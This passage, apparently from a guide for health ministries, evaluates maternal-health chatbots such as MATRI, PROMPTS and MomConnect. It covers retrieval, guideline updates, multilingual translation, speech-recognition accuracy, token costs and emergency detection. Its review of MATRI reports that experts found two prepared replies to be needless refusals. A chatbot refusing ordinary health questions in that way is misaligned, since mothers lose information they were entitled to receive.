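Ministries can use different methods for different questions. Approved answers make most sense for emergencies and for the few dozen questions that come up every day, where careful wording is worth the effort. Generated answers are more useful for the many rare questions.

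### MATRI

MATRI, an assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India, combines the two methods in this way. Carnegie Mellon University built it with a hospital, a public-health non-profit and Nivi, the company behind the askNivi chatbot (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *MATRI*). It runs on Nivi's WhatsApp platform in English, Hindi and Assamese. It isn't a government service, but its documents are specific to maternal health in India, and its tests are unusually thorough.

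The software first checks whether the woman sending a message is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. It then uses fixed rules to search for phrases such as "heavy bleeding". A phrase doesn't count if "no", "not" or a similar word appears in the 50 characters before it, so "I have no heavy bleeding" doesn't cause a false alarm. As described, this rule would also miss "No one is home and I have heavy bleeding", though a later check might catch it.

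If no rule matches, the software compares the message's embedding with those of 22 emergency symptoms. It classifies the message as an emergency if the similarity is at least 0.50, and as needing same-day care if it is at least 0.30 but below 0.50. In an emergency, the woman gets only a reply that experts wrote in advance. If the message is classified as needing same-day care, she gets a prepared warning followed by a generated answer.

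All other questions go to a search that merges embedding and BM25 results by reciprocal rank fusion, reorders them, and passes seven passages to the model. The model may use only those passages and may not recommend specific prescriptions. It must label the urgency of the case before answering, and the software can still replace the answer with the emergency reply based on this label.

Experts wrote 150 patient profiles to test the routing, and the team turned each into a message in all three languages, making 450 tests. MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care (88.5%) and raised 24 false alarms among the other 180. Of the 135 immediate emergencies, it missed four and gave 14 the less urgent same-day advice, so 13% of women with an immediate emergency would not have been told to seek care at once.

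Of MATRI's 263 escalations, 160 came from the check that runs after the model writes its answer. The other 103 came from the rules and symptom matching, which are the predictable part of the design. MATRI's safety therefore depends heavily on its language model.

For the search, the team used 100 artificial questions, each with several passages that helped to answer it.

| Search method | At least one useful passage in the top five | Share of useful passages in the top ten |
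|---|---|---|
| Keywords only (BM25) | 43% | 22% |
| Embeddings only | 67% | 35% |
| Both, merged | 75% | 40% |
| Both, reordered by a general model (MiniLM) | 83% | 48% |
| Both, reordered by a medical model (MedCPT) | 74% | 43% |

Merging clearly helped, but even the best method left more than half of the useful passages out of the top ten. An answer may therefore draw on a relevant passage but miss another that gives an exception or a danger sign. The team chose MedCPT because a language model judged the final answers produced with it to be slightly more correct and complete. However, the only statistically significant difference in that comparison favoured MiniLM, so the choice looks weakly supported.

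The same kind of judge then scored answers to 781 real questions that Nivi's scripted service could not answer. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3, correctness averaged 1.52 with neither retrieval nor routing, 1.57 with retrieval alone and 1.39 with both. Jha and colleagues take this as support for combining retrieval and routing. But only 17 of the 781 questions triggered a prepared reply. If all 17 had gone from the worst score to the best, the average would have improved by 17 × 2 / 781, or 0.04, far less than the 0.18 difference between retrieval alone and both. Something else must have differed between the versions, perhaps the instructions to the model.

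At first, the language-model judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down admissions of uncertainty and treated advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. The team fixed much of this by giving the judge the retrieved passages. Any ministry that uses a language model to mark its chatbot's answers should expect the same bias against national guidelines.

Three maternal-health experts reviewed the 17 prepared replies and considered 15 appropriate, including all four for emergencies. The other two were needless refusals. The experts also rated 59 ordinary answers, but Jha and colleagues use these ratings only to measure how well the judge agrees with people and don't report how good the experts thought the answers were.

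The pilot began in January 2026. From 27 February, Nivi randomly assigned new users to MATRI or to its existing system, which sorts each question into a category and presumably sends a prepared reply. The table covers each user's first 14 days.

| | MATRI | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 14,961 | 15,038 |
| Sent at least one substantive message | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Substantive messages per assigned user | 1.14 | 0.73 |
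| Substantive messages per active user | 5.32 | 3.59 |
| Maternal-health messages per assigned user | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Active on two or more days | 8.7% | 7.4% |

MATRI's users wrote 57% more messages, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance. It is less clear whether they benefited more, since a woman may write again because the first answer helped or because it confused her. The count also leaves out button presses and numeric replies, which could understate use of the older system if it relies more on menus. Nearly four in five women in both groups sent no substantive messages. The pilot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the team's controlled tests used GPT-4-Turbo, so the test results don't carry over directly to the pilot. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that more messages don't prove better knowledge or health, and a separate trial of MATRI has ethical approval.

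### Where grounding fails

An outdated guideline can be worse than none. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven models a superseded edition, all seven did worse than they had with no guideline. Old documents are easy to retrieve by accident. *Expanded Programme on Immunisation* (National Department of Health, South Africa, 2020), a copy of the December 2015 schedule, is still online. Under that schedule, nurses could not give the 12-month measles dose at the same time as any other vaccine. The revised schedule (National Department of Health, South Africa, 2024) applies that restriction only to babies under nine months. A chatbot that retrieved the old copy could cite an official document and would tell the mother of a one-year-old to come back another day.

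That schedule also shows why tables are difficult for software to process. The 2015 restriction appears as two asterisks beside the measles vaccine and a note at the bottom of the page. If the software splits the page between them, it separates the dose from its restriction, and the note no longer shows which vaccine it applies to. Scans are worse, because the software first has to recognise the characters and may drop an asterisk or put a number in the wrong column. A person should check every table of doses or dates, which is feasible because a national guideline has a limited number of them.

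Current documents can conflict too. In Timor-Leste, Rajaraman and his team had to decide whether to leave inconsistent guidelines out of Medibot or reconcile them. They arranged the sources in layers and showed citations, presumably so that some sources take priority and clinicians can see which one an answer came from. A chatbot team can rank documents, but the ministry has to decide which of two official doses is right.

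*ClinicBot* (2026) points out that ordinary search ranks passages by similarity and ignores clinical authority, so a textbook exercise can rank above the national guideline if its wording is closer to the question. One remedy is to label every passage with its country, date, disease and type of document, and to filter by those labels before searching. *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on five models, with a single doctor doing all the rating. Retrieval with filtering improved most of the models, while retrieval alone brought no significant improvement. The collection mixed official drug data with health content from search engines, so the filter had plenty to remove.

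Some questions have no answer in the documents. For 3.5% of the Kenyan cases, Ren found nothing relevant anywhere in MAM-AI's collection, and for another 7.1% nothing specific enough. A chatbot should say when this happens, but Eyre and colleagues' system identified only five of nine questions that its guidelines didn't cover, though nine is too few for a firm rate. Ren tested whether a chatbot could refuse to answer when even the best passage fell below a similarity cutoff, but none of the cutoffs worked. The strictest threw away three-quarters of the good passages, and most of what it kept was still not good enough. A ministry therefore can't assume that its chatbot will decline questions that the documents don't answer, and should include such questions in its test set.

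A chatbot can also recommend a treatment that is correct and current but unavailable. In April 2024, South Africa's schedule already included a combined measles and rubella vaccine, but clinics were still using up the old measles-only one, and the health ministry had no date for the change, according to Health-e News' *SA child vaccination differs in public vs private sector* (2024). Medical Brief reports that cuts in foreign aid have raised the risk of running out of malaria supplies. Guidelines don't show what a clinic has in stock, so a chatbot would need a live connection to stock records, which many clinics keep on paper or update late. Without that connection, a tool for health workers can list the alternatives that the guideline allows, as Medibot does. If the clinic has a phone, a public chatbot can suggest calling before a long walk there.

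### Keeping the collection up to date

Whoever is responsible for a guideline should also be responsible for its updates in the chatbot. Immunisation staff know when the schedule changes, and malaria staff know when the first-line drug changes, but they may not think of the chatbot. The ministry therefore needs a named person who hears about every change and can withdraw an answer the same day, while the technical team loads the new text. Many ministries will find this sort of control over guidelines harder to achieve than installing the software, but Rajaraman concluded from Medibot that a country needs it before a chatbot can work well.

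Each page of *Primary Healthcare Chapter 13 Immunisation* (2024), from South Africa's National Department of Health, carries the label "Version1.1" and the date 6 December 2024, so anyone can see whether a copy is current. The chatbot team should record that label and date, the date the guidance takes effect, and the date it loaded the file. Guidance can take effect months after it is published, so an answer based on a new version may describe practices that clinics have not yet adopted.

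People reuse file names, so Ren stored a checksum for every document, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. Each passage also has its own code. After an update, the team can compare the old and new codes to see which passages changed. If every approved answer is stored with the codes of the passages it is based on, the team can also list the answers that staff need to review.

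On the day a new guideline takes effect, the team must remove the old one from the chatbot's search, or the chatbot could answer the same question from either version. The team should keep the old guideline in an archive, because a complaint about past advice has to be judged by the guideline in force at the time. It should also record which version was used for each reply, so that if a dose turns out to be wrong, staff can find the people who received it and write to them.

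After each update, the team should run its test questions again. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* lists performance after guideline updates, version control and citation accuracy among the things to check before such a system supports live decisions. If South Africa moved its first measles dose to nine months, for example, the team would first have to change the expected answer in the test set, or the chatbot's correct answer would be marked wrong.

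## Answering in local languages

A chatbot that follows current health guidelines still doesn't help a mother who can't read its answers. Services often cover fewer languages than they appear to. In its prize entry for MomConnect, published by ITU, Reach Digital Health says the service provides everything in all 11 of South Africa's official languages. But according to the National Department of Health's page as of September 2026, only the text messages come in all 11, and WhatsApp is in English.

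Both statements can be true, because the content exists in all 11 languages. But only the department distinguishes between the channels, so its statement is the better guide.

Neither account lists the languages in which the software can answer questions. Ask-a-Question's documentation still lists Zulu as a future language, so a woman who gets her reminders in Zulu and replies in it may have to wait for someone on the helpdesk.

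### Four designs

| Design | What it needs | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers translated by people | Translators, and health staff to check their work | A fixed sum per answer and language, and more at every revision | The software picks the wrong answer, or one language keeps an old version |
| Machine translation into English and back | A translation system that covers the language | Two translations per message | A medical term or a "not" gets lost on the way in or out |
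| A model that works directly in the language | A model that knows the language well, and tests to prove it | More tokens per answer | The answer is fluent but wrong, incomplete or in another language |
| Speech added to any of these | Speech recognition, and a recorded or synthetic voice for replies | Processing every recording | The software mishears the question |

Translating approved answers is mostly a fixed cost. Suppose a ministry has 500 answers of 75 words each and wants them in ten more languages. Translating those 375,000 words would cost $37,500 at an assumed ten cents a word, plus the time health staff spend checking the translations. Sending a translated answer then costs about as much as sending an English one. But if a new guideline changes ten answers, translators have to revise 100 translations. Until they finish, the service may give a Zulu speaker and an English speaker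 different dates for the same vaccine.

Human translation can also be poor. South African law requires public health communication in indigenous languages such as Xhosa, but inadequate translations still limit access to essential health information, according to *Advancing health equity through language policy and practice in Nelson Mandela Bay* (2026).

Machine translation lets a ministry keep its guidelines, cards and model in English, but only if a translation system supports the language. Oshiwambo has over a million speakers in Namibia and Angola, yet Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator did not offer it as of September 2026, according to *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026). Even in supported languages, systems that translate everyday text well do worse on specialised medical terms, as the University of Cape Town's *IsiXhosa Medical Machine Translation* explains for Xhosa.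 A ministry may not need a dedicated translation system, though. In *Benchmarking IsiXhosa Automatic Speech Recognition and Machine Translation for Digital Health Provision*, Blocker (2025) compared several systems on medical consultations and found ChatGPT and Google's translator among the best.

A model that works directly in the local language skips both translations. This is the simplest design to build, and for large languages such as Swahili or Hindi it may well be the best way to generate new text. For smaller languages, the fact that a model produces an answer is little evidence that the answer is accurate. Leading models can write Oshiwambo, for example, but the planned benchmark has not yet tested whether the text is accurate.

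A ministry can also combine designs by using machine translation for the incoming question and replying with a card that a person has translated. An error in the machine translation might then bring up an irrelevant card, but it couldn't change the dose written on a card.

### How errors add up

Suppose a woman sends a voice note in Yoruba. The software transcribes it, translates it into English, produces an answer and translates that back. If each of the four steps keeps the meaning 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the share of answers that survive is:

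0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Even if each of the four steps is 95% reliable, nearly one in five answers to spoken questions goes wrong. Typed questions skip transcription, which raises the share of correct answers to 86%. If transcription keeps the meaning only 75% of the time and the other steps stay at 95%, only 64% of answers to spoken questions are correct.

Errors are correlated across steps because a noisy recording, an unfamiliar dialect or a rare disease makes several steps harder at once. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time for nine users in ten, but only 68% of the time for the tenth, who speaks a dialect that was rare in the training data. The average for each step is still 95%, and the overall share of sound answers rises to 85%. But while most users get a sound answer 92% of the time, the dialect speakers get one only 21% of the time, too rarely for the service to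 be useful to them.

An error in one step can also cause an error in the next. Developers usually test translation on clean sentences, but here the input is a transcription that may contain mistakes. A wrong word ending that a person would hardly notice can change the meaning of the translation. The translator's success rate is then below 95%, and the overall rate could fall below 81%. Sometimes a later step corrects the error, as when a model uses context to interpret "measels vaxin" as the measles vaccine.

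Because of these effects, a ministry can't calculate the quality of its answers from the scores of the separate steps. It needs native speakers to compare final answers with the original questions, separately for each language and dialect. The software can also restate the question for the user to confirm ("You are asking about bleeding after birth. Is that right?"). This takes an extra message but lets the user correct a mistake before she gets advice based on it.

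### How well software understands speech

The usual measure is the word error rate. It compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

The word error rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words. It also counts all errors equally. If a woman says "I have no bleeding", transcribing this as "I have bleeding" reverses the meaning but gives an error rate of 25%, while "I am having no bleeding" keeps the meaning and gives a rate of 50%.

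*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) measured word error rates on unscripted speech, which includes background noise and hesitations. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, and Sahara-v2, a speech model built for African languages.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Zulu | 23.7% | 25.6% |
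| Amharic | 24.9% | 25.3% |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Xhosa | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Akan | 45.6% | 30.7% |
| Fulani | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| Average of 14 languages | 32.1% | 23.8% |

At these rates, the transcript of a 15-word question contains about one wrong word in Swahili and about four in Hausa. A Swahili voice service therefore looks feasible now. In Fulani, even the better system gets about one word in three wrong.

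All three researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. To clean the two largest collections, they looked for clips on which their best-performing model did unusually badly and removed those with bad audio or a mismatched transcript. That model was presumably Sahara, and it may have benefited because they didn't apply the same check to clips on which other models did badly.

Sahara's error rate was 16% on clips labelled as being about health, but software assigned the topic labels, and fewer than half were correct in a sample that people checked. Its error rate was higher for sentences with numbers (20%) and names (23%), which is a concern when the number is a dose or a week of pregnancy. Speaking English doesn't solve this problem. Most systems had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands in African-accented English, according to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*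 (2025).

Drug names can be even harder for speech software to recognize. When actors read Blocker's Xhosa consultations aloud, Google's software missed nearly all the treatment terms. Recognition of Xhosa has probably improved since then, but a ministry should still test drug names separately.

Good training recordings are scarce for many languages, especially on sensitive subjects. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) worked on three Ghanaian languages for which the largest set of transcribed speech they could find was the Bible. They trained a small speech model on about 90,000 Bible recordings and tested it on recordings about young people's sexual and reproductive health. Its word error rate fell from 109% to 65% in Ewe, but only from 107% to 95% in Twi and from 99% to 88% in Dagbani. Older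 models built for each language had error rates of 56% to 64% on a different set of health recordings, so the new model is probably no better, which is unsurprising because the Bible doesn't cover subjects such as contraception.

The same group runs KasaHealth, a voice app on adolescent health that uses other speech models. Fifty people tried it in May 2026. Of these, 70% rated its transcription good or excellent, and all 26 ratings of its health answers were positive. But 16 of the 17 ratings for Ewe, which included ratings of translations, were negative. The testers also found English health terms with no local equivalent. Their approval suggests that people would use such an app, but it isn't evidence of medical accuracy, which they weren't in a position to judge.

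### Why some languages cost more

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. The tokenizer, which splits the text, uses a fixed list of tokens that developers build from common letter sequences in a large sample of text, usually mostly English. A common English word is therefore often a single token, while a word in Odia, a language of eastern India, may be split into single letters or even parts of letters. Suppliers charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so the same answer costs more and takes longer in Odia.

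*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into each language. The table gives the number of tokens in each language for every English token. OpenAI uses its newer tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | OpenAI, older (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | OpenAI, newer | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
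|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Nepali | 4.77 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Assamese | 6.29 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The tokenization penalty has shrunk a lot for most languages, but not for Santali on OpenAI's models. Sarvam's results show that the penalty is avoidable in Indian scripts. The three researchers work for a company that has its own tokenizer to promote, but they published their code and counts, so anyone can check them.

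By one estimate, the monthly bill for a support chatbot with 100,000 chats on GPT-4o would be about 57,000 rupees ($600) in English, 89,000 ($940) in Hindi and 284,000 ($3,000) in Odia. On Sarvam 105B, the Odia service would cost about 5,100 rupees ($54). Prices per token vary so much that the choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, so a ministry would have to test whether the cheaper model is good enough.

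In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compares the number of tokens per word in African languages with the number in English. On OpenAI's newer tokenizer, the ratios are 1.35 for Hausa, 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba, 2.26 for Zulu and 7.36 for Amharic. Somide treats these ratios as the extra cost of the same content, which is correct only if both languages use the same number of words. Zulu often uses one word where English uses several. If a Zulu translation has 30% fewer words than the English original, it needs only 2.26 × 0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as many tokens. Amharic is almost certainly expensive even after such a correction, though much less so on Google's Gemma 4, where its ratio is 2.47.

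Somide estimates that a triage service with 200,000 queries a month would cost about $51,000 a year in English and $377,000 in Amharic. But the estimate is based on 1,000-word questions and 1,500-word answers, which are far longer than most people would want to type or read on a phone.

The extra cost is also smaller than the token ratios suggest when a chatbot draws on English guidelines, because the retrieved passages stay in English. For example, an English exchange with 1,500 tokens of retrieved passages, a 30-token question and a 100-token answer would cost 0.29 cents at GPT-5's list price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In Odia, the question and answer take five times as many tokens, which raises the total to 0.71 cents, or 2.4 times as much. Having the model answer in English and then translate wouldn't avoid the extra cost, since it would still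 have to write the Odia text.

Somide also warns that languages that need more tokens per word leave less room for retrieved text. By these figures, a model that can take in 128,000 tokens has room for about 14,000 words even in Amharic, which is plenty for a chatbot that retrieves a few short passages.

### The study of Nepali answers

A large study in Nepal shows that limiting the length of a chatbot's answers can do more harm than the cost of the answers. Between October 2023 and February 2024, 9,035 people from all seven provinces asked a chatbot about sexual and reproductive health. About a fifth were female community health volunteers, and the rest were members of the public. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, either alone or with retrieval from 22 documents, most of them from the health ministry's information centre. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive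 Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) had four specialists rate the answers to 14,132 questions.

Only 35.1% of the answers were "proper", meaning accurate, complete, relevant, in the language of the question and free of other faults. The specialists rated 62.1% as accurate and 13.8% as inaccurate; the remaining quarter or so were presumably partly accurate. They considered 98 answers unsafe to follow.

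Sharma and colleagues also state that 74% of answers were incomplete, which can't be right if 35.1% were proper. Their percentages for the five kinds of usability fault add up to 100, so 74% is probably the share of these faults that were omissions.

Many answers were incomplete because the team had limited their length in tokens, and 65% stopped in the middle of a sentence. Arimbur and colleagues found that Nepali takes almost five times as many tokens as English on GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so the same limit allows only about a fifth as much text in Nepali. The newer tokenizer makes this difference much smaller, but a ministry should still check any length limit in every language it offers.

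The chatbot also did not always answer in the language of the question. People asked 84.2% of the questions in Nepali, but only 73.5% of the answers were in Nepali, so at least one in eight Nepali questions got an answer in another language or a mixture. Most people typed Nepali in Latin letters, while the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari, the usual script. Some people switched to English after misspellings led to poor answers.

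The researchers repeated 100 of the questions with GPT-4. It answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5, and 12 of its answers were proper, compared with one. These questions must have been harder than average, since GPT-3.5 did far better on the full set. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were replies in Latin letters to questions in Latin letters. GPT-4 did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari. A ministry could therefore have the model write in Devanagari and use ordinary software to convert its answers to Latin letters for people who prefer them.

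GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so the 35.1% figure is weak evidence about a chatbot built today. The questions may also be atypical, because people took part in group sessions where they could see each other's screens, which probably discouraged the most private questions.

### Spelling, mixed languages and local names

If a Kenyan mother asks "Chanjo ya surua ni lini?" (Swahili for "When is the measles vaccine?"), a keyword search for her words finds nothing in an English vaccination guideline. The software can translate the question first or use a multilingual embedding model, which matches texts by meaning across languages. Such models tend to be weaker in languages with little training text. Matches across languages also often score lower than matches within one, so a cutoff that works for English questions may reject relevant passages for Swahili ones.

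An inexpensive improvement is to store several real questions in the local language with each card. The search can then compare a Swahili question with other Swahili questions, including ones with common misspellings, and still return the right card.

Code-mixing makes it harder to choose the language of the reply. If a message is half Hindi and half English, software that detects a single language has to pick one, and may pick differently for the next message. Training on real messages helps. PROMPTS in Kenya uses a model trained on questions in Swahili, English and Sheng, a youth slang that mixes the two with other languages, according to Jacaranda's profile of the service.

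Local names for illnesses cause errors that are harder to spot. Swahili speakers often call diabetes "sukari", which also means sugar, so a literal translation can turn a question about a disease into one about food. People may also avoid the medical word. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) studied this in Lahore, Pakistan, where many young women can't discuss menstruation openly.

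The research began with workshops for 30 college students. They all avoided Urdu script on their phones and wrote Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), often mixed with English. In conversation they used euphemisms such as "after marriage" for pregnancy. One woman's relative had described menopause as the age when women are "no longer excused" from prayer, because Islam exempts menstruating women from it. A model that takes these phrases literally could easily miss a question about pregnancy or menopause.

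The researchers then built a WhatsApp chatbot on GPT-4o, with answers written or checked by a gynaecologist. Seven of the students tried it for a week. GPT-4o kept switching languages, so the team added a small program that classified each message as Urdu or English. They also stored rephrased questions in Roman Urdu and English alongside the answers.

In the main test, 13 women exchanged 403 messages with the chatbot over two weeks. Five wrote in Roman Urdu, five mixed Urdu and English, and three used only English. Their spellings included "Licoria" and "likoriya" for leukorrhoea, a vaginal discharge, and "Uratrus" for uterus. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and saw no harmful or medically wrong answers, though a few hundred messages are not enough to rule out an error rate of around 1%.

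Many people in Pakistan believe that foods and medicines have a "hot" or "cold" quality, called taseer, that affects the body. One woman asked a chatbot whether her dental medicine was "warm" and had therefore caused bleeding. The chatbot interpreted "warm" as temperature and told her that medicines aren't warm. Its answer was medically correct, but it didn't address her belief and may have made her trust the chatbot less. A better answer would have acknowledged the idea of hot medicines before explaining which drugs can increase bleeding.

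Grammar also affected trust. Urdu verbs show the speaker's gender, and the chatbot happened to use feminine forms. One woman said she began asking it personal questions only after she concluded from the verb forms that it was female. Ministries should choose these forms deliberately, but also make clear that the user is writing to a machine.

Most of the 13 women didn't want to speak instead of typing, though speech would have solved the spelling problems. One said she would hesitate to talk about her problems aloud, and at least six shared a phone with a mother or sister. All 13 were students who could write comfortably, so women who can't read might well choose differently.

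### Adding a language

India is building shared language tools for all its public services. Bhashini, its National Language Translation Mission, began in July 2022 and is meant to let people use digital services in their preferred Indian language, including by voice, according to IANS's *Delhi Assembly begins trials of BHASHINI's AI powered live transcription* (2026). A ministry could connect a chatbot to these tools instead of building its own speech recognition and translation.

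Bhashini relies partly on the public for its data. Volunteers contribute language samples through the Data Daan programme, and a guided platform, Granthika, collects written and spoken material. IANS's *Multilingual AI can improve access to medical information* (2026) describes a health version of the programme, which gathers the everyday phrases people use for their symptoms, along with the matching medical terms. This could help with the kind of problem that Shahnawaz and colleagues found, because ordinary translated documents rarely contain such phrases.

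So far, Bhashini's best-known uses in health are tools for clinicians. IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) lists dictated notes and discharge instructions at a hospital in Puducherry, dictated notes for army doctors, and conversations between doctors and patients in different languages at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. The institute is also extending a voice prescription tool from two departments to the whole hospital, according to Webindia123's *BHASHINIs voice prescription tool moves from pilot to wider rollout* (2026). A patient at home may never learn that the software misheard her, whereas a doctor can correct a misheard drug name before signing a prescription.

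Jacaranda Health started with one language and one subject. In 2019 it gave PROMPTS software that sorted messages by urgency and sent prewritten replies. Its Swahili model, UlizaLlama, followed in 2024 with funding from Google's foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), according to IDRC. Jacaranda designed the model so that other organisations can run it on their own servers and adapt it to their subject and language.

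Less is known about how well UlizaLlama answers. Jacaranda's Jay Patel told Context that the team was initially aiming for about 85% accuracy, which would leave roughly one answer in seven wrong. At the time, replies took a few minutes, and Patel hoped to cut this to under one minute.

Jacaranda has since extended the model to Hausa and Yoruba for its expansion into Nigeria, according to its local partner, eHealth Africa. PROMPTS launched in Kano State in March 2026 in Hausa and English, with a target of 25,000 mothers. Hausa is the main language there, so Yoruba will matter more if the service spreads to the south-west. Jacaranda also wrote messages for Kano about local pregnancy myths and malaria, which is common in the state. eHealth Africa planned to ask community health workers what else mothers there needed to know.

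## Recognising emergencies and handing over to staff

A ministry can't stop people from writing to its chatbot in an emergency, even if it tells them that the chatbot only gives information. Many don't know that what they are describing is dangerous. Makueni County's *A Standard Template for Partner Collaboration* (2024) describes a woman who texted PROMPTS at 36 weeks pregnant because she had been spotting blood for two days. Jacaranda, which runs PROMPTS, called her and told her to go to the nearest health facility. The hospital diagnosed bleeding that threatened the pregnancy and did an emergency caesarean, and both mother and baby survived. This is Jacaranda's own success story, but it is believable that the woman's message was just a question, which only someone who knew what bleeding at 36 weeks can mean would have recognised as an emergency.

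Such messages aren't rare. In *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), two nurses sorted 11,129 texts from pregnant women and new mothers by how soon a nurse should reply. They judged that 21.4% needed a reply immediately or within two hours. Most of those women were probably not in mortal danger, so the share of true emergencies would be smaller.

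Missing an emergency is the most serious of a chatbot's common errors because the user still gets an answer. A woman who reports serious bleeding may get a sensible reply about ordinary spotting, which may persuade her to stay at home. No nurse will read her message because the software has already answered it. A false alarm usually takes up only a few minutes of a nurse's time.

### Ways to detect urgency

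According to IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*, MomConnect's first urgency check used keywords to flag messages, such as those mentioning intense nausea during pregnancy. Keyword rules are cheap, and a nurse can read the whole list and correct it. But they depend on spelling. One Indian parent wrote "Baby ko goindice, Hogya", meaning that the baby had jaundice, with a spelling nobody would have thought to list. Keywords work best as the first of several checks, as in MATRI.

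IDinsight's *Urgency Detection* describes two other methods available in AAQ, the software behind MomConnect's answers. In both, staff first write a list of urgency rules, such as "Bleeding from the vagina".

The first method calculates the cosine distance between the embedding of the message and the embedding of each rule. This is 1 minus the cosine similarity, as Palo Alto Networks' *Cosine distance* explains, so a smaller distance means a closer match. The method is fast and takes little compute, but embeddings handle negation poorly, so "I have no bleeding" may be almost as close to a rule about bleeding as "I have bleeding" is.

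According to the documentation, AAQ marks a message as urgent if its distance is greater than a limit called URGENCY_DETECTION_MAX_DISTANCE. This is almost certainly backwards. Suppose the limit is 0.5, "I am bleeding a lot" has a distance of 0.2 from the bleeding rule, and "Thank you, sister" has a distance of 0.9 from every rule. If AAQ followed its documentation, the thank-you message would go to a nurse and the message about bleeding would get an automatic answer. The setting's name also makes sense only if urgent messages have distances below the maximum.

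The mistake is probably only in the documentation, but it could still do harm by leading an engineer who wants to catch more emergencies to lower the limit when she should raise it. Anyone who installs AAQ can check which way the limit works by sending it those two messages.

The second method asks a language model to score the message against each rule, and AAQ flags the message if the probability is above a minimum set by the operator. A model can handle negation and odd spelling much better than the other methods, but it costs more and takes longer. There is also no guarantee that about 80 of every 100 messages scored at 0.80 are urgent, so the operator has to choose the minimum by testing it on real messages.

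Either method can only find what is on the list. The list that Zhao and Samey used to train their model for MomConnect has 18 danger signs, nine for the mother and nine for the baby. They are sensible, but all of them are physical. If a mother writes that she wants to die, or that her husband beats her, her message matches none of them, and the nearest option is "NOT URGENT". Women do write to MomConnect about more than symptoms. In *Optimising mHealth helpdesk responsiveness in South Africa*, Engelhard, Copley and colleagues (2018) analysed 65,000 messages, some of which reported mistreatment.

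PROMPTS uses a less direct method, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*. Their model, in use since June 2022, estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. Experts have given each topic a risk score, and the software combines these scores with the probabilities into a single number that helpdesk staff can use to sort their queue.

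Weighting each possible topic's risk score by its probability can rank a possible emergency too low. Suppose trouble breathing has a risk score of 90 and umbilical cord care has a score of 5. A message that is 80% likely to be about the cord and 20% likely to be about breathing gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 22. It would rank below a message that is certainly about a mild fever, with a score of 30, even though it may be about a baby who is having trouble breathing. A separate rule could send any message with a real chance of being about one of the highest-risk topics to the front of the queue.

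### Asking a follow-up question

Some messages are too vague for any method to classify. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) let models label a message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". A chatbot could respond to the third label by asking the user a question. They tested the models on 3,156 real WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. On average, the five best models missed 5.3% of emergencies in English, 6.5% in Indian languages and Nepali written in their own scripts, and 7.7% in the same languages written in Latin letters.

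The true miss rates are probably higher, because the "correct" labels also missed some emergencies. A group of three language models produced these labels using the replies that medical staff sent, and all three were among the five best models in the test. When Khullar and colleagues checked the group against 300 messages labelled by people with clinical backgrounds, it identified only 86.8% of the emergencies. If the tested models also missed every emergency that the labels missed, they would miss about 19% of emergencies in messages written in Indian scripts (1 − 0.868 × 0.935 = 0.19).

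The models also labelled 20% of the Latin-letter messages that were clear enough to classify as "insufficient information", compared with 11% of those in Indian scripts. GPT-4o, for example, identified a question about the eighth month of pregnancy as a general inquiry but still labelled it too vague. Converting messages to their usual script first closed most of the performance gap between scripts. GPT-4o's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 75.3% to 80.1%, compared with 81.3% on messages that people had typed in those scripts.

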